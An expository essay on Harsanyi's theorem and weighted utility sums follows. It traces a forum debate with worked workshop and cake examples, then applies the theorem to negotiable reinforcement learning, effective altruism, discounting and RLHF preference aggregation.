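Wei Dai's main objection is that a rule for choosing from whatever options are available may pick a Pareto-optimal one every time without maximising the same weighted sum every time. The objection doesn't rely on any unusual values.

Suppose the mayor has a workshop that only one resident can use. He can give it to Ana, with utilities (1, 0), give it to Ben, with utilities (0, 1), or draw lots at any odds. The possible pairs of expected utilities lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and he chooses the pair with the largest product. If Ana's chance is x, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest at one half, so he tosses a fair coin, giving each an expected utility of 0.5. This choice maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. With any other weights, the sum is largest when he gives the workshop outright to the person with the larger weight.

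Now suppose the workshop has a kiln, which doubles its value to Ana and makes no difference to Ben. The line runs from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the product is 2x(1 − x). The mayor again tosses a fair coin, which gives expected utilities of (1, 0.5). The weights must now be 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so that Ana's 2 and Ben's 1 count equally.

| | Mayor's choice | Weights that fit it | Choice with weights 1 to 1 | Choice with weights 1 to 2 |
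|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain workshop | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 to 1 | any point on the line | (0, 1) |
| Workshop with kiln | (1, 0.5) | 1 to 2 | (2, 0) | any point on the line |

No single pair of weights fits both choices. In each case, the weights that fit make every point on the line equally good, so they don't single out the mayor's choice.

Wei Dai had in mind two rules from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of people's gains over what each would get without an agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. If Ana and Ben both get zero without an agreement, both rules lead to a fair coin toss for either workshop. Another commenter, kilobug, framed the objection as a point of logic. The theorem establishes that each Pareto-optimal choice has some weights that fit it, but not that a single set of weights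 fits them all. An agent with a utility function needs a single set, at least for all the choices it makes itself.

### Choosing before the options are known

Nisan replied that the mayor should consider his choices together. If he has a probability for each set of options he might face, a rule for choosing from each set is a single policy, with one expected utility for Ana and one for Ben. Suppose the two workshops are equally likely. A mayor who always tosses a fair coin gives Ana an average utility of 0.75 and Ben 0.5. If he instead gives the plain workshop to Ben and the one with the kiln to Ana, the averages are 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so Ana is better off and Ben is no worse off.

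The improvement comes from the mismatch in the weights. If Ana gives up her half chance of the plain workshop, she loses 0.5 and Ben gains 0.5. If Ben gives up his half chance of the kiln, he loses 0.5 and Ana gains 1. The residents can also share the benefit by letting Ben keep a 5 per cent chance of the kiln. The averages are then (0.95, 0.525), which both prefer to the fair coins. AlexMennen had used the same idea to argue against an AI that always helps the worse-off person.

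The new policy does maximise a single weighted sum. With weights of 2 for Ana and 3 for Ben, the plain workshop is worth 2 if Ana gets it and 3 if Ben does, while the workshop with the kiln is worth 4 if Ana gets it and 3 if Ben does. So Nisan had shown that the objection does not justify the mayor's coin tosses if he knows the odds and can commit himself in advance. He is wasting something the residents want, and this is clear without comparing Ana's gains with Ben's.

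Nisan's reply assumes that the mayor can commit to a policy in advance. When the plain workshop becomes available, Ana may well ask for her coin toss, since the kiln that would have compensated her never came. If he gives in, he returns to the policy that both residents would have rejected beforehand.

### Weights that depend on the odds

Wei Dai answered that the mayor could apply his bargaining rule to whole policies instead of to each workshop. For example, the mayor could choose the policy with the largest product of average utilities. He would then waste nothing, but the weights that fit his policy would depend on the odds. The commenter credited another contributor, Benja, with a similar argument.

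| Chance that the workshop has a kiln | Ana's chance of the plain workshop | Ana's chance of the one with the kiln | Average utilities | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 100% | (0.6, 0.6) | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | (1, 0.5) | anything from 1 to 2 up to 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 0% | 62.5% | (1, 0.5) | 1 to 2 |

Only the chance of a kiln differs between the rows. Ana's and Ben's utilities and the mayor's idea of a fair compromise stay the same, yet no pair of weights fits both the first row and the last. When a kiln is likely, Ana expects to do well from it, so the rule gives Ben a larger weight to compensate. In a passage that Mongin quotes, Sen had asked for weights that stay the same when people's utilities change, but these weights change even when the utilities don't.

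Nisan suggested that a mayor who is unsure of the odds could average over them. If he thinks the chance of a kiln is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent, he should plan as if it were 50 per cent and keep the resulting weights as he learns more. This gives him one set of weights, but another mayor with the same residents and the same idea of fairness would get different weights if he started with different beliefs.

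It also matters when the mayor adopts the weights. Suppose he has been tossing fair coins and now wants to improve. Yesterday, when both workshops were equally likely, both residents would have welcomed the policy with averages of (0.95, 0.525). Today he learns that there is no kiln. Giving the plain workshop to Ben would now lower Ana's average by 0.5, and the fair coin is already Pareto optimal. Nisan added a note to the post accepting that which improvements a person can make depends on her beliefs, and that it isn't clear whether she should use her present or earlier ones. Nisan also commented that the weights can depend on what we think the world is like, "rather than being a pure representation of values", and that readers who don't understand the proof were likely to misinterpret it.

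### Deciding first and finding the weights afterwards

Wei Dai also concluded that weights found this way only describe a decision that has already been made. To find them, we have to work out which policies are Pareto optimal, choose an acceptable one, and read the weights off the slope of the Pareto frontier at that point. A commenter on AlexMennen's post had written of a similar claim that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, but a computer can output such a number without multiplying any primes.

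Another commenter, Vaniver, gave an example in which the weights seem more useful. Two people pool their money for a lottery ticket that might win them a koala, a lemur or a macaw. Vaniver's expected utility is 0.66 for the koala ticket, which has a 20 per cent chance of a koala, and 0.64 for the lemur ticket, which has a 30 per cent chance of a lemur. The other person's expected utilities are 1.24 for the koala ticket and 1.86 for the lemur ticket. The lemur ticket has the higher weighted sum unless Vaniver's weight is more than 31 times the other person's, so even a rough idea of the weights is enough to choose a ticket. Vaniver thought two people could find a range of weights acceptable for one lottery and a range for another, and then pick weights from the overlap.

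There is no overlap in the two-workshop example, because each choice fits only one ratio of weights. Bargaining can produce odd ratios in Vaniver's example too. Suppose not buying a ticket is worth 0.635 to Vaniver and 1 to the other person. Vaniver then gains only 0.025 from the koala ticket and 0.005 from the lemur ticket, while the other person gains 0.24 and 0.86. The product of their gains is larger for the koala ticket, and Vaniver noted that being indifferent to the deal would be a way of winning the argument. Vaniver also allowed them to choose by spinning a wheel, and the product is then largest if they buy the koala ticket about 57 per cent of the time and the lemur ticket otherwise. Only weights of 31 to 1 fit that choice. Those weights reflect how little Vaniver would lose by walking away, which is no reason for an AI to count Vaniver's utility 31 times as much in its other decisions.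 Vaniver accepted that such weights vary with the options and with people's bargaining power, and that this strong position would vanish if a ticket offered an ibis that Vaniver desperately wanted.

Vaniver defended a weaker claim, that people who can agree on a solution can always find weights for an agent that will carry it out. Wei Dai asked why they would do this when they could program the AI with their utility functions and the bargaining rule, and let it choose. To use weights, they would have to apply the rule themselves, extract the weights, and then build an AI to repeat the calculation. Vaniver replied that he was claiming only that they could do it, not that they needed to. Even this claim is too strong for the workshops, because the AI with the fitting weights is indifferent between the fair coin and every other lottery.

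Weights estimated from old decisions could still be useful for new ones. Vaniver pointed out that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments often did better than the expert on new cases, because it left out the expert's lapses and tiredness. If the mayor had stable priorities but applied them carelessly, we could estimate his weights from his record and use them to correct him. But if he always tosses a fair coin because he thinks that fair, the change in weights from 1:1 to 1:2 isn't a lapse. An estimate between the two ratios would give Ben every plain workshop and Ana every kiln. Nisan recommended that policy when both are equally likely, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether the mayor should prefer it.

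Nisan and Wei Dai disagreed less by the end. Nisan agreed that someone whose policy happens to maximise a weighted sum needn't calculate expected utilities to follow it, and that the theorem doesn't help anyone work out their weights. Wei Dai accepted that people can probably make local improvements to the way they decide, but thought this was very different from replacing it with the maximisation of a sum. An agent would also have to consider facts it hasn't yet deduced and whether it will stick to its plans, and evolution may have equipped us to handle these better than a formula that ignores them.

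Nisan gave charity as an example of a worthwhile improvement. Small donors often divide their money among several causes, and Nisan could "pretty confidently" recommend giving it all to the best one, with some exceptions. If a donation is too small to change how much good the next pound does, giving to a single cause is best under any fixed weights, unless two causes tie. Wei Dai found the advice reasonable but didn't see what the theorem contributed to it. Nisan conceded that the donor would still have to decide which cause to support.

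## The theorem in AI research and effective altruism, 2017 to 2026

In the example of the two workshops, the mayor, Ana and Ben all agreed on the chance of a kiln, but people who share a machine may disagree about such odds. Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the University of California, Berkeley, worked out what the machine should do in that case in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). The people could be a couple with a household robot or two nations with one very powerful AI. MIRI argued in *New paper*, its announcement of the result, that developers would have more reason to cooperate, and less to race one another, if they had a formal way to settle disagreements about an AI's aims.

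### A robot, a cake and a bet

Critch started from Harsanyi's weighted sum, with two parties bargaining over the weights. He showed that a machine with fixed weights can pass up a policy that both parties prefer.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to find a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or halve it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They disagree only about what the robot's sensors will show. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the cake, so a robot with fixed weights makes the same choice whichever colour it sees.

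| Alice's share of the total weight | Robot's choice | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| More than 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At exactly one third, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half.

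Alice and Bob both prefer betting on the colour to getting half a cake for certain. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy.

Critch's rule for such cases keeps a weighted sum but lets the weights move. Let w₁ and w₂ be the starting weights. After each observation, the machine chooses the action that maximises

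w₁ × P₁ × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂ × E₂(u₂).

Here P₁ is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁(u₁) is the utility she would now expect from the action, by her own beliefs. P₂ and E₂(u₂) are the same for Bob. Suppose each starts with a weight of one half. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's numbers are swapped.

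Like Nisan's, the proof starts with a weighted sum that the Pareto-optimal policy maximises, but each party's expected utility now uses that party's own beliefs. Alice's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by how likely she thinks each observation is. To maximise the whole sum, the machine must, after each observation, maximise a sum in which Alice's and Bob's weights are multiplied by P₁ and P₂, the probabilities they gave to that observation. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so their relative weights never change. Critch presents this special case as Harsanyi's formula.

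Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) took the idea further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They built a simple agent of this kind and observed how it behaved in a simple environment. They described Harsanyi's theorem as the result that, when people have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a sum with fixed weights. That description is closer to Nisan's theorem than to Harsanyi's.

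### Paying for good forecasts with influence

The shift in weights also affects decisions unrelated to the forecasts. Suppose an AI that starts with equal weights must decide what the town builds on its plot. Ana thinks that it rains on 80 per cent of mornings, and Ben thinks 50 per cent. After two rainy mornings, the AI must multiply Ana's weight by 0.64 and Ben's by 0.25, so Ana now counts 2.56 times as much as Ben. The pool has the highest weighted sum only while Ana's weight is at most twice Ben's, so the AI builds the library. After two dry mornings, it would have built the car park.

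Critch admitted it is a little counterintuitive that the machine must give more weight to the better forecaster's wishes as well as to her predictions. He explained it as settling a bet. Ben accepts the arrangement in advance because he thinks two dry mornings are as likely as two rainy ones, and Ana accepts it because she thinks two dry mornings are very unlikely. Giving Ana's wishes more weight doesn't imply that her gains are larger than before or that she deserves more.

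But the parties agree to the bet only because their beliefs conflict. If the cake is really equally likely to look red or green, each gets an average of 15 from the bet, less than from half a cake. Ana and Ben made the same mistake when they both wanted to sell the plot to the developer. The machine-learning researcher Silviu Pitis criticised the 2018 paper on these grounds in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). Pitis pointed out that the outcome is worse for everyone when the machine is better informed than the people it serves, and recommended working towards shared probabilities.

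Critch had assumed that each party already knows what the other believes and has decided not to change its own view. He conceded that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, and suggested that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. The assumption is more reasonable for two nations that could each build their own AI. Each will use its own beliefs to compare a joint project with the alternatives, and won't sign just because the other's forecasts are better. An AI that simply tries to do people good has no such reason to act on a mistaken forecast. If it uses the best available probabilities for everyone, the weights no longer need to change.

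The parties set the starting weights by bargaining, and Critch's theorem holds for any weights they choose. He noted that a machine that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal. In the cake example, the robot settles the bet the same way whenever Alice's starting share of the weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. If her share is only one tenth, the robot halves a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Alice's expected utility is then 18 and Bob's is 29. She would refuse if she could get half a cake without Bob's cooperation, so what each party can get alone limits the weights they could agree on. Critch expected this to tempt people to exaggerate their alternatives, or how much the machine's decisions affect them. He also recognised the difficulty in the workshops example, where the fitting weights made every lottery equally good. He suggested changing people's utility functions very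 slightly so that only one policy would be best.

### Weights for strangers

Some people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have used the theorem to argue that donors should think like utilitarians. They argue that a donor who wants to be guided by other people's good, and not by her own feelings, should accept strong Pareto and the vNM axioms. The good she does is then a weighted sum of the benefits to each person, and if she acts alone, she can set the weights without bargaining. If a million people would each gain equally from a mosquito net and all have the same weight, a million nets do exactly a million times as much good as one.

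This conflicts with most people's feeling that helping 1,000,010 people is no different from helping a million. It also lets large groups, such as the poor in distant countries, farm animals or future generations, outweigh everything else. Some defenders of the argument admit they have no principled way to set the weights, but think any reasonable weights would have this effect.

The theorem supports part of this. With fixed weights, half the nets do half the good, and a donor who values the first thousand nets highly and the rest hardly at all breaks one of the axioms. But she can still give each of the million strangers a millionth of her neighbour's weight, so that a million nets for them count as much as one net for her neighbour. Calling that unreasonable requires a moral judgment about weights that the theorem doesn't contain. The theorem also starts with a fixed list of people, so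 it doesn't settle whether animals or people who may never exist belong on it.

A popular short proof is meant to establish a stronger result, that the axioms lead to an equally weighted sum. But one step assumes that utilities of (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good. This is anonymity, the extra condition that d'Aspremont and Mongin used to make the weights equal. Without it, the weights could be 3 and 1, so that (2, 0) scores 6 and (0, 2) scores 2.

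Strong Pareto is more demanding than it first seems, for donors and for anyone else. Suppose Ana has made Ben a promise. If she breaks it, their utilities are (51, 10), with Ana's first, and if she keeps it, they are (10, 20). Later they find a bicycle that is more useful to Ana. If she gets it, their utilities are (50, 10), and if Ben gets it, they are (11, 20). Many people would give the bicycle to Ana. But breaking the promise is better for Ana than getting the bicycle, and just as good for Ben. Keeping the promise is worse for Ana than letting Ben have the bicycle, and just as good for Ben. So anyone who accepts strong Pareto and gives Ana the bicycle must also want her to break her promise. A utilitarian can answer that breaking a promise in real life does further damage, which these utilities leave out. Someone who thinks promises matter apart from their effects has to reject strong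 Pareto.

### Goals that differ in patience

Pitis applied the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a stream of numerical rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts 90 per cent as much as one today, and one the day after counts 81 per cent as much. Pitis asked how to combine the rewards of several people or goals. Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum whose weights are the same in every situation, and Pitis left their values open. He chose Pareto indifference over a stronger condition so that a sociopath's preferences could have negative weight. If everyone else is indifferent between two options, the combined ranking may then put the one the sociopath prefers lower.

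Summing causes problems when the goals have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day whether to work or play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
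| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up always playing, which it values least of the four.

Pitis excluded this by requiring dynamic consistency, which means the agent ranks tomorrow's options today as it will tomorrow. He proved that if people's discount factors can differ, no ordinary reward function meets both this requirement and Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Ana is indifferent between two policies and Ben isn't. The combined ranking of the two policies and of mixtures of them then depends only on Ben, so it must discount the future as he does. If the roles are reversed, it must discount as Ana does, so the two discount factors must be equal.

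Pitis's solution is to let the reward depend on the past. Seen from today, tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's, and tomorrow's work counts 0.9 times as much as today's. The agent carries these factors forward as weights. Playing again tomorrow and then working scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from tomorrow scores 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The weights on whole plans, seen from today, never change, but the weights on each day's rewards shift towards work, the more patient goal. After five days, work counts about 19 times as much as play.

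If the two goals belong to two people who share a robot, the impatient person loses influence every day. Critch's weights also shift over time, but towards whoever forecasts better. Pitis proposed an alternative, historical discounting, that gives up some consistency to be fairer between generations. The drawback, as with a promise to Ana that she will always count equally, is that the robot will sometimes abandon a plan its owners preferred at the start.

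### Objections to aggregating preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reported that writers on alignment usually give a technical argument based on Harsanyi's theorem for combining everyone's preferences. They cited Critch and Russell's 2017 paper and a 2018 text by Abram Demski. Their version of the argument relies on weak Pareto, as AlexMennen's did.

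Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected the argument for two main reasons. One is that people's preferences can be incomplete. Ana may be unable to rank a career as a nurse against one as a musician, even if nurses' salaries rose slightly, so she has no vNM utility function to put in the sum. The objection is sound, but it doesn't have to end the project. Danan and colleagues had shown that a group that can't compare everything may still act on a set of weightings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention work on partial comparisons and incomplete social rankings. An AI that worked this way would sometimes have no answer, as Yudkowsky's could.

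Their other reason is that comparing one person's gain with another's needs a justification that utility theory can't provide. They think some such comparisons are possible. If one person finds a mask slightly inconvenient and another would fall seriously ill unless the first person wore it, the illness should count for more. But this is a moral judgment that somebody has to defend. Harsanyi had conceded much the same about the weights in 1955. The objection applies to anyone who expects the theorem to determine the weights, and much less to someone who uses it only to justify adding utilities.

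Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also objected to how developers collect preferences. If we ask users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes out copyrighted stories, most may say yes. A sum of their answers might measure their enjoyment, but it would leave out what they think about the rights of writers. This objection concerns what goes into the sum, so a utilitarian can accept it and collect better data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argued that an impartial AI that maximised the sum for all of humanity would face impossible calculations, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building one would have an incentive to do so.

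Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with rules that the people it affects negotiate for its role. Alice and Bob can agree to halve the cake without deciding whose enjoyment is greater. The proposal's main advantage is that agreements like this are easier to reach than a common scale for every outcome. But where there is no obvious equal split, as with the town's plot, the parties still have to decide whose wish gives way. They also allow rules that people would hypothetically accept. To predict those, a designer has to make assumptions about each person's bargaining position, and those assumptions can favour Ana over Ben as easily as unequal weights can.

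### What pooled feedback adds up

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a single reward function to all the choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone choosing one answer over another depends on the difference in their rewards. It treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's choices. In his survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern (2026) described this step as fixing the trade-offs between people's values without making them visible.

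According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best-fitting reward function ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every other option a voter ranks below it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point and credit it to Siththaranjan and colleagues. This function is not Harsanyi's sum. Suppose Ana and Ben always choose the building they like better and compare every pair equally often, and the reward function can give each building any number.

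| Building | Borda points, three buildings | Borda points with the playground added | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Pool | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Car park | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Playground | | 2 | 1 |

With three buildings, the rewards are all equal, so a system trained on them would be indifferent between the pool and a coin toss between the library and the car park, though Ana and Ben both prefer the pool. Adding the playground, which neither puts first, gives the pool the highest reward. The system would then prefer the coin toss to the playground, although Ana and Ben are both indifferent between them. That violates Pareto indifference, so no weighted sum of their utilities matches the system's ranking.

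The table assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. When they don't, how often they choose it gives some information about how strongly they prefer it, but not much. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two options. Seventy per cent of users slightly prefer the first, with a utility difference of 1, and choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent strongly prefer the second. If their utility difference is 3, they choose the first about 5 per cent of the time, and if it is 10, almost never. The first option therefore wins about 53 per cent of all comparisons in one case and 51 per cent in the other. It gets the higher reward both times, even though the average utility of choosing it rather than the second is −0.2 in one case and −2.3 in the other. Once people almost always choose the same option, a stronger preference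 has little effect on the count.

### Sums in recent machine learning

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify their goal of recovering the average utility of all users. Their statement of the theorem adds a requirement that the group treat users symmetrically, which is why the weights are equal. The theorem requires utilities over lotteries, but they acknowledge that theirs cover only definite answers.

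Symmetry requires a common unit of utility. Aouad and colleagues' model provides one, but they do not explain why it is fair. The model assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a utility difference of 1 between two answers means that any user would choose the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If Ana chooses carefully and Ben clicks in a hurry, the model gives Ana larger utility differences, even if the answers matter equally to both. Aouad and colleagues write that the users with the most consistent choices either care most or have the best-informed opinions. A utilitarian would accept only the first as a reason to count someone more.

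Their remedy for ordinary RLHF, the sign estimator, looks for the reward function that agrees with the largest number of individual choices. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair prefers the option with the higher average utility, so the method ranks the options correctly. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. However, the result depends heavily on the symmetry condition. The condition fails in the example with two options, because the minority's feelings are far stronger than the majority's, and the sign estimator also chooses the option with the lower average utility.

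*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem but uses a rule that the theorem excludes. According to the paper, Harsanyi showed that only a positive weighted sum satisfies the vNM axioms and a condition called Bayes optimality. But the paper's own rule, a generalised Gini function, has weights that depend on people's utilities and can count the worse-off person more. If the worse-off of two people has two thirds of the weight, a group that maximises the expected score prefers (0.4, 0.4) for certain to a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although both people prefer the flip. The group that scored outcomes by the lower utility made the same choice. An egalitarian may have good reasons for the rule, but Harsanyi's theorem does not support it.

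Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the theorem more carefully. They cite it only to justify considering weighted sums, and they take the weights as given. They describe each answer by a list of features and each person by how much they care about each feature. They calculate how much each person gains or loses from a model, compared with choosing between answers at random. They also find that when the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, pooled RLHF affects everyone's welfare just as if the developers answered each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice. A developer who hires more labellers like Ana therefore gives her tastes more weight, whether or not anyone intends it.

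In one of their datasets, with 2,387 people, the utilitarian sum, RLHF, and a rule that follows a randomly chosen person each left some people worse off than random answers would have. The researchers therefore let the designer set a minimum level of welfare for each person. They proved that maximising the sum subject to these minimums is the same as maximising a sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the data, the minimums lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people were hard to protect.

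In the workshop example, suppose the mayor starts with equal weights and guarantees Ben an expected utility of 0.5. Because of the guarantee, he tosses a fair coin for the workshop with the kiln instead of giving it to Ana, and the weights that fit this choice are 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben. For the plain workshop, a fair coin already satisfies the guarantee at equal weights, so Ben needs no extra weight. The final weights therefore depend on the options as well as on the designer's values, as Wei Dai had argued in 2013. But here the designer states the starting weights and the guarantee openly, and anyone can dispute them.

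Other recent authors say explicitly that the theorem leaves the weights open. In its survey of social choice for engineers, *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) places the comparisons between people in the weights of Harsanyi's sum. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) explains that the weights are open because utility can be measured in many valid units, each of which gives a planner a different sum to maximise. If everyone's comparable utilities have the same range, the sum becomes the 0-to-1 rule of relative utilitarianism. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that choosing the weights and minimums gives power to whoever does it. They write that who should choose is "a governance question that we do not address".
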